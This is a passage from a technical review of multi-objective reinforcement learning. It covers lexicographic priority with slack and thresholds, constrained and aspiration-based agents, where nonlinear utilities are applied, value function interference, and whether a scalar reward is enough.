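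Under strict priority, no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety, so the rule itself makes one goal dominate. Suppose option X scores 0.90 on safety and 50 on the task, while option Y scores 0.95 and 5. The agent picks Y. Even if X scored 0.949 on safety and five million on the task, the agent would still pick Y because of a 0.001 difference in safety. The task score matters only when safety scores tie. Continuous scores almost never tie exactly, and an agent's learned estimates of them are even less likely to, so the task hardly ever affects the choice.

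Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call the strict order too rigid because it rules out accepting even a minimal risk in exchange for a large cost saving. Lower objectives matter only if several options count as equally good on the higher ones. Designers can create such ties with slack, which lets the agent fall a little short of the best score, or with thresholds, above which all scores count as equal.

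### Slack

With a slack of 0.06 on safety, the agent considers every option within 0.06 of the safest and picks the one that does best on the task. Y is the safest at 0.95, but X is close enough at 0.90 and does better on the task, so the agent picks X.

Wray and colleagues developed their version for a car that can drive itself only on some roads. The driver wants a short trip and little manual driving. In their model, the order of the objectives and the slack can depend on the situation. If the driver is tired, limiting manual driving comes first, with no slack. If the driver is alert, travel time comes first, perhaps with enough slack to include more roads where the car can drive itself.

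Their planning algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, first computes the best attainable value of the top objective in every state. It discards actions that fall too far below that value, then repeats the process for the next objective with the remaining actions. If the agent loses the full allowance, η, at every step, its total discounted loss can reach η/(1 − γ). Wray and colleagues therefore set η to (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the total loss within a slack of δ. With a total slack of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent may give up only 0.01 at each step. They say designers can relax this worst-case guarantee in practice.

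The algorithm converges if, among the parts of the state space with different priority orders, the part with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. This can happen when one part contains the goal and the values elsewhere depend on it.

Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* extends slack to agents that can't fully observe their situation. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use slack to limit side effects that the designer didn't foresee. Their agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback and treats reducing that penalty as one of the objectives in the priority order. This mitigated the side effects in tests on three problems.

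A drawback of slack is that the agent's choice can depend on options it doesn't take. Suppose a third option, W, scores 0.97 on safety and 0 on the task. The cutoff rises from 0.89 to 0.91, which excludes X. The agent then picks Y over W because Y does better on the task. Adding W therefore changes the agent's choice from X to Y and lowers its task score by 45 units.

### Thresholds

A threshold caps an objective's score at a fixed level. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) introduce the idea in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* with a hungry ass standing halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. An ass that cares above all about preventing theft never moves and eventually starves. A sensible compromise is to eat enough to stay alive and, subject to that, to lose as little food as possible. Gábor and colleagues cap the score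 for eating at the amount needed for survival. All policies that keep the ass alive then score the same on eating, so the ass chooses the one that loses the fewest plates.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) applies this to any number of objectives. It replaces each score except the last with min(τ, score), where τ is the threshold for that objective, and then applies strict priority. The last objective has no threshold. For options X and Y, the choice depends on the threshold for safety:

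| Rule | Safety of X and Y after clipping | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 0.90 and 0.95 | Y |
| Threshold of 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 | X |
| Threshold of 0.92 | 0.90 and 0.92 | Y |
| Threshold of 0.97 | 0.90 and 0.95 | Y |

With a threshold of 0.80, both options are safe enough, so the agent chooses between them by task score. With 0.92, X falls short and loses regardless of its task score. With 0.97, both fall short, and the rule is the same as strict priority. Adding option W would not change the choice at a threshold of 0.80 or 0.92.

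An objective therefore has absolute priority below its threshold and no weight above it. With a safety threshold of 0.80, the agent would choose an option scoring 0.80 on safety and 51 on the task over X, giving up 0.10 of safety for one more unit on the task. Once the agent meets every threshold, it chooses only by the last objective, so scores on the others are likely to fall towards their thresholds whenever that helps the last one.

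### Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

To learn policies under this rule, researchers have adapted Q-learning. In the version that Gábor and colleagues proposed, the agent keeps a separate Q-value for each objective and works as follows:

1. In the current state, the agent starts with all available actions.
2. It replaces each action's Q-value on the most important objective with min(τ₁, Q₁) and keeps only the actions with the highest result.
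3. It repeats this with the next objective, using only the remaining actions. For the last objective, it skips the clipping and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Occasionally, it tries a random action instead, in order to explore.
4. After acting, it updates the Q-value for each objective i towards min(τᵢ, rᵢ + γVᵢ). Here rᵢ is the reward it has just received, and Vᵢ is the highest clipped Q-value in the next state among the actions that the more important objectives allow there.

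Clipping stored values at the threshold can make the agent conclude that an action falls short when it actually meets the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and an action gives no immediate reward but leads to a state with a value of 2. The action is worth 1.8, but the agent has stored the next state's value as 1, so it calculates 0.9. The same error can occur without discounting when outcomes are random. An action that leads to a return of 0 or 2 with equal probability has an expected return of 1, which meets the threshold, but if the agent clips the 2 to 1 before averaging, it gets 0.5.

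Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that their recursion gives only a lower bound on the true clipped value, so the agent may miss the best policies. However, any policy that meets the threshold according to the recursion also meets it in reality.

In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) found more problems when they used a neural network to estimate the Q-values. Their car had to avoid collisions before attending to traffic rules and comfort. Suppose the reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the threshold is −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99. By their formula, an error of just over 0.001 in the network's estimate can make a safe action look unsafe. They also warn that the thresholds apply to one decision at a time, so the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad over a whole trip, even if a policy that meets the thresholds exists.

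Their solution was to learn the Q-values without clipping and use slack when choosing actions. This makes the algorithm a learning version of lexicographic value iteration. The algorithm passes only a list of acceptable actions from one objective to the next, so engineers can replace the learned component for an objective with hand-written rules.

### Why the usual recursion fails

Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. This requires that the best continuation depend only on the current state. When a threshold applies to the total reward, the best continuation also depends on how much reward the agent has already collected.

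*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives the example of a driver crossing the country on toll roads. His employer will reimburse tolls up to a fixed budget, and within that budget he wants the most enjoyable trip. Suppose he reaches a city where the scenic road costs 40 dollars. He should take it if he has 60 dollars left but not if he has 20, so a policy based only on the current city can't make the right choice in both cases.

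If the agent's state includes the remaining budget, an ordinary reward can express the task. The driver gets the enjoyment of the trip if he stays within budget, and a penalty proportional to his overspending if he doesn't. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this reward ranks trips in the same order as the thresholded rule, but they caution that it may be hard to learn from. Until the agent discovers how to stay within budget, every completed trip earns a penalty, so the agent may learn to avoid arriving.

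The recursion also assumes that the agent will maximize the same objective from the next step on. A thresholded agent often won't, because it later chooses among acceptable actions according to other objectives. Its Q-values therefore overestimate the return on objectives that it won't keep maximizing.

### Agents that never reach the goal

Tercan and Prabhu show the effect of this optimism in a small maze. The direct route from the start to the goal takes two steps but crosses a bad tile, while a detour around the tile takes four. The primary objective rewards only reaching the goal, and the secondary objective is to avoid bad tiles. The agent should take the detour.

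Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows each action's unclipped Q-value on the primary objective, assuming the agent then heads straight for the goal.

| Position | Action | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Onto the bad tile | 0.9 |
| Start | Onto the detour | 0.729 |
| Beside the goal | Into the goal | 1 |
| Beside the goal | Into the wall | 0.9 |

With the clipped recursion, the agent can't learn the detour. With discounting, only the final step into the goal reaches the threshold, so before that step the agent considers only the primary objective and crosses the bad tile. Without discounting, every action has the threshold value, even walking into a wall, because the agent expects to go to the goal afterwards, and so it has no reason to go there.

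Slack doesn't help. It must be at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 to allow the detour, but less than 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to stop the agent from walking into the wall beside the goal. With a slack of 0.171, the agent takes the detour but doesn't have to enter the goal, because walking into the wall touches no bad tile and counts as acceptable at every step. Both requirements can hold only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose one close to 1.

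This is consistent with the guarantee that Wray and colleagues proved. A slack of 0.171 per step allows a total loss of up to 1.71, which is more than the goal is worth. Limiting the total loss to 0.5 would require a slack of 0.05 per step, which is too little for the detour. Tercan and Prabhu observe that slacks small enough for the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want.

Tercan and Prabhu suggest that earlier experiments missed the problem because the last objective happened to push the agent to finish. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, the agent loses a point for each extra step. Even with such an objective, an agent may be unable to learn sensible compromises. Tercan and Prabhu describe a longer maze with four rows of bad tiles, where avoiding any row takes two extra steps. The penalties are 5 in the first and last rows and 4 in the middle two, so a natural policy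 is to avoid only the first and last. If a fixed threshold is low enough to permit the early detour, the agent goes around all the later rows as well. Using a slack large enough for the last detour makes it go around all the earlier rows, because discounting reduces the effect of a delay when the goal is further away.

They also tried to make the Q-values realistic by calculating them from the actions the agent would actually take, but the values then oscillated. Once walking into the wall became acceptable, its Q-value was calculated as if the agent would keep doing it, so the value fell until the action was no longer acceptable. The value was then calculated as if the agent would enter the goal next, so it rose again.

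### Projecting the direction of learning

Tercan and Prabhu's main solution uses policy gradient methods instead of Q-values. These methods run a policy for whole episodes, estimate how small changes to its parameters would affect the return, and adjust the parameters in the direction expected to improve it most. Because they measure what the current policy achieves, they don't depend on optimistic assumptions about later steps.

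The lexicographic projection algorithm finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and calculates the direction that improves it fastest. If this would harm a more important objective, the algorithm uses the nearest direction that doesn't. For example, a policy with two parameters is like a point on a map. Safety improves fastest to the east, and the task improves fastest to the north-west. Moving north-west would reduce safety, so the agent could go due north, which still improves the task and initially leaves safety unchanged.

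In practice, each step has some length, and the safety score may curve downwards along the way, so the algorithm keeps a margin, an angle Δ. With Δ at 10 degrees, the agent heads 10 degrees east of north, which improves safety slightly. A larger margin protects safety better but slows progress on the task. If no direction satisfies the margin for every relevant objective, the algorithm stops. One variant ignores objectives that are well above their thresholds, so the agent can let those scores fall somewhat.

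Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with small enough steps, the algorithm improves the current objective without lowering the more important ones until it can no longer do so. The proof assumes that the objectives are smooth, concave functions of the parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. Learning was unreliable in their maze experiments. The policy succeeded in at least 90% of episodes in 4 of 10 training runs when reaching the goal was the primary objective, and in 7 of 10 when avoiding bad tiles was primary.

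### Guarantees for near-strict priority

Skalse and colleagues prove stronger results by staying close to strict priority. In their value-based algorithm, the agent keeps a Q-value for each objective and treats actions as tied if their values differ by no more than a small tolerance. When it updates its Q-value for an objective, it considers only the next actions that every higher-priority objective allows. Learned values fluctuate, so without the tolerance, noise in the safety estimates would break a true tie before the agent considered the task objective.

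They prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Future rewards must also be discounted, or every episode must end. The most demanding condition is that the tolerance be smaller than the gap between any two actions' true values, which the designer generally can't know in advance. Taken literally, this condition rules out exact ties, so the top objective would settle every choice. The condition should presumably apply only to values that differ.

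Skalse and colleagues show that, for any larger tolerance, the agent eventually loses at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ on each of the top two objectives, compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. This is the same bound as for slack. They give no such guarantee for lower-priority objectives. The results also describe only the policy at the end of learning, so the agent may behave unsafely before then.

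### Constraints and multipliers

Engineers often treat safety as a limit instead of a higher priority. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its return on one objective, subject to limits on the others. A common method is to add a penalty for breaking each limit and adjust the penalty's weight, called a multiplier, during training. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the agent stays within it.

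Suppose the agent with 10 units of effort to divide between objectives A and B must maximise A while producing at least 4 units of B. With a multiplier of λ, it maximises a + λ(b − 4), where a and b are its outputs of A and B. While λ is below 1, the agent puts all its effort into A, and the shortfall in B raises λ. Once λ exceeds 1, it puts all its effort into B, and the surplus lowers λ. If λ changes by 0.1 for each unit of shortfall or surplus, it rises by 0.4 in a round devoted to A and falls by 0.6 in a round devoted to B. In the long run, the agent spends three rounds on A for every two on B, so it averages 6 units of A and 4 units of B per round.

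At any moment, then, this agent maximizes a weighted sum and puts all its effort into one objective. Changing the weight in response to the agent's performance prevents A from dominating permanently. However, if the designer asked for 12 units of B, the multiplier would rise forever and the agent would put all its effort into B.

Skalse and colleagues use multipliers in their second family of algorithms, which adjusts the policy directly. The agent improves its return on the top objective and, more slowly, its return on the next. A multiplier penalises the agent if its return on the top objective falls more than a small tolerance below the level already reached. The limits come from the agent's own progress rather than being set by the designer. These algorithms have the same convergence guarantees as the single-objective method they build on. Depending on that method, the guarantee may be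 only that no small change to the policy would improve it.

A lexicographic agent can aim for the greatest attainable safety even if nobody knows what that is, whereas a constrained agent needs a numerical safety threshold. But the lexicographic agent keeps improving safety beyond the point where a constrained agent would turn to the task. In one experiment, a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe region. The two lexicographic algorithms that used multipliers were more aggressive than the constrained ones in reducing the penalty for leaving the region, and they earned less reward. In a large grid with unsafe squares, the value-based lexicographic agent was the safest but earned no reward.

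### Aiming for a region

Constraints and thresholds still leave one objective for the agent to maximise without limit. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) remove this maximisation because they worry that hard optimizers push a slightly wrong score to extremes. Their agent only has to make its expected totals fall within a given region of acceptable totals, called an aspiration set. For example, a shopper might have to buy 10 pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most 1 euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, because the region already specifies the acceptable trade-offs.

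The agent needs a model of its environment to calculate the totals it could achieve from each state. Calculating the full set would take a lot of computation, so Dima and colleagues approximate it using a few reference policies. With two quantities, three policies define a triangle of totals that the agent can reach by mixing those policies. In each state, the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and gives each action its own smaller target region, so that the average stays within the original region. After it acts, it sets a new target region for the state it has reached and repeats the process.

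Suppose the agent should deliver 5 parcels on average. One route allows 0 to 4 deliveries and another allows 6 to 10. The agent can toss a coin to decide whether to aim for 4 on the first route or 6 on the second. It never delivers exactly 5, but it still meets its aspiration because the guarantee covers only the expected total. Dima and colleagues prove the guarantee for finite environments in which the agent can't return to an earlier state.

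Usually many policies satisfy an aspiration, so the agent can choose one that favors cautious actions. Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria for this choice. The method is useful where more of a quantity is not always better, but designers still have to describe the acceptable region correctly.

Steering towards a region is an older idea. Mannor and Shimkin (2001), in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, developed a learning algorithm that keeps an agent's long-run average rewards within a target set, even if other agents or nature behave unpredictably.

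### Choosing the thresholds

People often find it easier to state a threshold than a weight. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a threshold, "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with a slack that allows a trip at most 20% slower than the fastest one. The two can lead to very different behaviour. If the fastest trip takes 15 minutes, the threshold lets the driver take a scenic route of up to 30 minutes, but the slack allows only 18. If traffic raises the fastest time to 40 minutes, the slack allows 48, but the threshold requires the fastest trip, however unpleasant, even though the driver will be late anyway.

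The exact threshold can matter a great deal. Any threshold up to 0.90 leads to X and any higher one leads to Y, so raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 would make the agent lose 45 units of the task. A designer who doesn't know which scores are attainable can't tell whether a small change will have a large effect or none.

A designer who wants to cap a trip's total tolls at 100 dollars can't express that cap as a single threshold on discounted tolls, because payments late in the trip count for less. Two trips with the same total can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

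Some methods set the tolerance or threshold automatically. Skalse and colleagues suggest making the tolerance a proportion of the best Q-value when the scale of the rewards is unknown. Tercan and Prabhu also cite a heuristic that sets thresholds during training based on the agent's performance so far. The heuristic makes an unattainable threshold less likely, but it also gives a poorly trained agent easier requirements.

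### When no policy meets every threshold

Under TLO, the agent meets as many thresholds as it can in order of priority, and the first one it can't meet dominates every objective below it. Suppose a delivery robot prioritizes safety, then punctuality, then energy use, with thresholds of 0.9 for the first two. If the best attainable punctuality is 0.85, the robot will use any amount of energy to raise punctuality from 0.849 to 0.85. Even when a threshold is attainable, the robot may pursue it indefinitely if it can't be certain of having met it.

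A constrained decision process doesn't rank its constraints, so it doesn't specify which to give up if they conflict. Tercan and Prabhu suggest solving a series of constrained problems instead. The agent starts with the most important constraint and adds the others one at a time until no policy satisfies them all. It could save time by testing half the list first and then narrowing down the point of failure. But in practice, a learning agent can't easily tell whether a combination of constraints is impossible to satisfy or just slow to learn.

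Lexicographic agents can still learn a lower-priority objective when the top one is too hard to learn. Skalse and colleagues trained agents to drive through a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions as the first priority and reaching the destination as the second. None of the algorithms had noticeably fewer collisions than a random driver, but the lexicographic agents still learned to reach the destination more often. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully, since the agents at least learned something useful. With a real car, however, it might be better not to drive at all if the agent hasn't learned to avoid collisions.

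An agent that has a model of its environment can check whether an aspiration is attainable before it acts, at least in the small environments that Dima and colleagues consider. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (2004) offers an alternative for unknown environments. The designer specifies a series of target sets, each containing the one before, and the agent learns to steer towards the smallest one it can attain. The designer thus decides in advance which requirements to relax, and by how much, if the strictest target is unattainable.

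## Applying the rule to steps, totals or averages

Besides picking a rule, a designer has to choose which scores it combines: the rewards from a single step, the totals for an episode, or the average totals expected over many episodes. The choice makes no difference under a weighted sum, because adding, averaging and weighting give the same answer in any order, but under a nonlinear rule it can determine whether the agent neglects an objective.

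*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three options. Here u is the aggregation rule, r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward vectors at each step, and E is the average over everything random.

| Placement | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Per-step utility | E[u(r₁) + γu(r₂) + γ²u(r₃) + …] |
| Expected utility of returns | E[u(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)] |
| Utility of expected returns | u(E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]) |

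### The same rule, different agents

Suppose an agent works six days a week and produces ten units a day, alternating daily between objectives A and B. Maximin applied to each day gives a score of zero every day, because one objective gets nothing. Over the week, though, the agent produces 30 units for each objective, so maximin applied to the weekly totals gives a score of 30.

Applying the rule to totals and applying it to averages can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can toss a coin between outcomes of (10, 0) and (0, 10). Its expected returns are (5, 5), and maximin of those is 5. But one objective gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, so the expected value of maximin is 0. A guaranteed outcome of (4, 4) scores 4 either way. An agent that applies maximin to expected returns therefore prefers the coin toss, while one that applies it to each outcome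 prefers (4, 4).

The next table compares four plans for the six-day week, without discounting. An agent that splits its day loses two units by switching, so it produces four of each.

| Plan | Maximin per day, summed | Expected maximin of weekly totals | Maximin of expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split every day | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Alternate days | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Toss a coin every morning | 0 | 20.6 | 30 |
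| Toss a coin on Monday for the whole week | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The scores never fall from left to right, because pooling days or weeks can hide a shortfall but can't create one. In the last column, expected returns can be balanced even if the objectives only take turns dominating. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid the Monday coin toss, even though it lets one objective dominate completely every week.

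Applying the rule to averages can be acceptable. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that edits large numbers of videos and cares about its average power use and speed. But a patient who will undergo a treatment once cares about the utility of his own outcome, not the utility of the average patient's outcome. Calculating utility at each step suits harms that don't accumulate. For example, the risk of injury in a car crash rises faster than the force of the impact, but many light bumps don't add up to one violent collision.

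The difference is greatest when each objective needs a minimum level, which *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) gives as a typical nonlinear case. If A and B each need at least 3 units, the coin toss meets both minimums on average, but no single outcome meets both.

The placement also affects the size of the values a curve transforms. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 on one objective at each of 100 steps. If it applies SFELLA at every step, gains totaling about 11 on another objective offset the losses. If it applies SFELLA to the totals, the loss is 10, which practically no gain can offset.

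### A test with toxic work

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can call for all three placements. In their example, a firm assigns three employees to three toxic tasks each day for a month. A large dose can injure someone within a day, while smaller doses do damage over a month or years. An employee's daily dose is the toxicity of the task times one minus the employee's skill, plus random variation. The toxicities are 70, 25 and 10, and the skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. Utility falls along an S-shaped curve as the dose rises, dropping steeply around 25 for a day and 400 for a month.

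The researchers trained a different algorithm for each placement. The per-day agent left the most skilled employee on the most toxic task. That employee received about 17.5 units a day, under the daily limit, but 525 over the month, well above the monthly limit. The agent that maximised the expected utility of monthly totals rotated the employees and kept each one's total close to 400, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The agent that maximised the utility of expected totals mostly protected the two more skilled employees at the third's expense. A fourth agent, which multiplied all three utilities, treated the third employee even worse.

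Where the rule is applied probably doesn't explain why the two monthly agents behaved differently. An employee at the 400 limit contributes 0.5 to the utility, so the balanced schedule scores about 1.5. Keeping the least skilled employee on the most toxic task all month scores above 1.9, because the other two then contribute almost 1 each. That schedule scores higher for individual months as well as for the average month, so the agent that balanced the doses had apparently not found its best schedule.

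The sacrifice happens because the utility curve flattens at high doses, so once an employee is far over the limit, further exposure barely lowers utility. With a concave utility, each extra unit of exposure would lower utility by at least as much as the one before. A nonlinear rule that isn't concave can lead the agent to abandon the worst-served objective, whether the rule is applied to steps, totals or averages.

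### Why the past matters

When a nonlinear rule applies to an episode's totals, the best action depends on what the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent using maximin can add 3 units to either A or B on the last day. If it has 6 units of A and 2 of B, it should add to B, which raises the minimum from 2 to 5. If it has 2 of A and 6 of B, it should add to A, even if everything else is the same.

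Under a weighted sum, past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them. The Bellman equation relies on this separation of past from future, and a nonlinear rule generally breaks it, as it did for the driver with a toll budget. Exponential rules come closest to preserving it. Under MORE, −exp(−(past + future)) equals exp(−past) × −exp(−future), so each objective's past rewards act as a weight on its future term. If the agent has earned 6 on A and 2 on B so far, B's term has e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of A's.

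The usual remedy is to add the running totals to the state, as with the driver's remaining budget. The agent then treats "in the workshop with (6, 2)" and "in the workshop with (2, 6)" as different states and can learn a different action for each.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that, with discounting, the state must include the time step as well as the totals, a requirement that earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning had missed. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent has collected (3, 2), and it can next collect either (0, 2) or (1, 1.5). After one step, future rewards count for 0.9 of their value, and maximin favours (1, 1.5), which gives a lower total of 3.35, compared with 3 for (0, 2). After seven steps, future rewards count for only 0.48 of their value, and maximin favours (0, 2), which gives a lower total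 of 2.96, compared with 2.72 for (1, 1.5).

The larger state has drawbacks. If the totals on three objectives can each be any whole number from 0 to 100, the number of states is multiplied by about a million. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) identifies another problem, which arises after training. An ordinary agent can work without rewards once it has learned its policy, but an agent whose policy depends on running totals has to keep measuring rewards to update them. This is difficult if the rewards came from people who rated its behaviour during training.

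An agent that maximises the utility of expected returns doesn't need this memory if it is allowed to randomise. In the table, tossing a coin every morning gives the same expected totals as alternating. Lu, Herman and Yu's *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, when returns are discounted, for any mixture of two memoryless policies there is a single memoryless policy with the same expected returns.

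### Value function interference

Running totals account for past rewards, but future rewards are uncertain. Multi-objective Q-learning usually stores the average future return on each objective and applies the rule to those averages. An agent that stores (5, 5) for the coin toss will give it a maximin score of 5 and prefer it to a guaranteed (4, 4), even if its designer wanted to maximise the expected utility of returns. Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference.

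They demonstrate it with two actions and three objectives. The utility is twice the first score minus the product of the other two. Action 1 yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both have a utility of 9. Action 2 always yields (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. Action 1 is therefore better in every episode. But its average return is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so an agent that applies the utility to average returns picks action 2.

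Vamplew and colleagues trained agents on this problem 100 times at each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one run ended with the wrong action. Higher learning rates sometimes led to the right one, presumably because the stored value then stays close to the latest outcome instead of the average. Such high rates probably wouldn't work in larger random environments.

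The same error can arise in an environment with no randomness. In a second problem, the agent first chooses between states B and C. In state B, it can choose (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), and in state C, its best option is (8, −3, −3). The two actions in state B have equal utility, so a standard agent picks between them at random. The stored value of going to B becomes an average of the two, and the agent learns to go to C instead.

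Always breaking ties in favour of the same action reduced the share of runs that ended with a wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points, but it didn't eliminate wrong policies. The agent's preferred action can still change while its estimates settle, which also distorts the average. Making one of the two actions worse by just 0.0001 led nearly all runs to the right policy. That is encouraging for problems without near-ties, though the action a large neural network ranks highest changes very often during training.

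Nonlinear rules are also sensitive to Q-learning's tendency to overestimate returns. If an agent overestimates every return by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly. Vamplew and colleagues added such an error to ten options in a version of Deep Sea Treasure and let the agent choose 1,000 times under varying preferences. The linear rule's choices never changed, the Chebyshev rule's sometimes did, and a thresholded rule made the most mistakes. In one case with a time limit of 13 steps, an error of 2.5 moved a 14-step option from eighth place to first.

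When the objective is the expected utility of returns, an agent can avoid interference by learning the utility directly. Once the state includes the running totals, the designer can reward the agent at each step with the increase in the utility of those totals. If the totals so far are 6 for A and 2 for B, then under maximin 3 more units of B earn a reward of 3, and 3 more units of A earn nothing. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the final totals, apart from a constant. Mertens and colleagues credit Cai and colleagues (2023) with a construction that likewise turns the problem into an ordinary one with a larger state and a single reward. Q-learning is then guaranteed, as usual, to find the best policy if the enlarged state space is finite and the agent tries every action in every state often enough. However, the agent no longer makes separate forecasts that people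 could inspect for each objective.

### What a single reward can express

The construction works only because it changes the state. Skalse and Abate examined what a designer can do with the original state and a scalar Markovian reward, a single number that depends only on the current state and action.

Under any scalar reward, the value of tossing a coin between two actions is the average of their values, so it can never exceed both. Maximin of expected returns gives the actions (10, 0) and (0, 10) a score of 0 each and the coin toss between them a score of 5, so no scalar reward can reproduce its ranking.

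Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a scalar Markovian reward can reproduce a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns only if some weighted sum of those returns gives the same ranking. Their proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Any expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights. If the new reward's return depends only on the returns of the original objectives, it must be a weighted sum of those returns. A scalar Markovian reward therefore cannot express strict priority, maximin or thresholds, except in trivial cases, such as a threshold so low that every policy meets it.

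The theorem assumes that the new problem has the same states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor as the original, and that all the objectives share that discount factor. It also requires the reward to reproduce the ranking of all policies. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, and that policy is deterministic and needs no memory, the designer can simply give the agent a reward of 1 for taking the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other.

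Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement on practical grounds. A learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too. The easy solution also requires the designer to know the desired policy already, which leaves little to learn.

They prove a related result about returns in individual episodes. A designer might want a new reward whose total is always some increasing function of the old total, such as its logarithm. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, that function can only be a straight line, which rules out the standard utilities for risk aversion. The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, but other functions are possible in an environment shaped like a tree, where each state reveals how the agent got there. Including running totals in the state provides much of the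 same information.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

These results bear on a dispute about the foundations of artificial intelligence. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a single scalar reward. They say this reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case and expect solutions to the general problem to cover it.

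Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, a reward vector with one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some compromises and that a single number cannot represent some rules, such as strict priority. They also argue that animals have no single objective. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an individual animal has separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which work on different timescales. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours or days.

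Skalse and Abate's theorem supports Vamplew and colleagues on the narrow question of representation. A scalar reward can't express the task if the state stays unchanged and the agent should rank policies by a nonlinear function of expected returns. It can express the weighted combinations that Silver and colleagues mention, but only because those are linear.

But the theorem does not rule out a scalar reward when the designer cares about the outcome of each episode. If the state includes running totals, a scalar reward can express the expected utility of returns for any numerical utility, including a risk-averse one. The reward vector then makes the task easier to specify, but the agent could in principle do without it.

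The disagreement persists for the utility of expected returns. Adding memory to the state doesn't help there, because a scalar reward still values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes' values. So the disagreement is partly about whether an agent should ever prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes. The standard axioms of rational choice rule this out, but a company that makes thousands of deliveries and cares about its averages has a reason to mix two kinds of route.

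The utility of expected returns is also more expressive than the expected utility of returns. Mertens and colleagues cite *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) for the result that the first can in theory reproduce every ranking of policies that the second can. This result assumes the designer can change the function, change the rewards and add more rewards, so it doesn't show that the two are interchangeable for a fixed set of objectives.

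None of this refutes the main hypothesis of *Reward is Enough*, which is about the abilities an agent would develop by maximising a reward. An agent could become highly intelligent while maximising a reward that ranks some policies differently than its designer would. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce abilities such as learning and imitation, but they argue that more sophisticated uses of language, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust, are far more likely to come from multiple objectives. That claim is plausible, but the argument for it is qualitative, and the theorem lends it no support.

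Their practical argument is stronger and doesn't depend on the theorem. An agent that receives separate rewards can learn about objectives that currently have little or no weight, so it can adapt almost immediately if its owner's priorities change. An agent that has only seen the combined number has no record of how much each objective contributed. This advantage holds even if the owner always uses a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues also consider it dangerous to build a general intelligence around a single reward, even if the approach would work. A rule that ranks policies wrongly does more damage when the agent is better at finding the policies the rule ranks highest.

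### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

Policy gradient methods don't need the Bellman equation, so they can handle a nonlinear rule more directly than Q-learning. To maximize the utility of expected returns, the agent estimates how a small change in its policy would affect each return and weights each effect by the rule's slope with respect to that return. With equally weighted logarithms and returns of 8 and 2, an improvement in the second objective counts four times as much as an equal improvement in the first. The agent recalculates the slopes as its returns change. Skalse and Abate suggest that this should work for any differentiable rule, including soft versions of maximin, but they leave developing such algorithms to future work.

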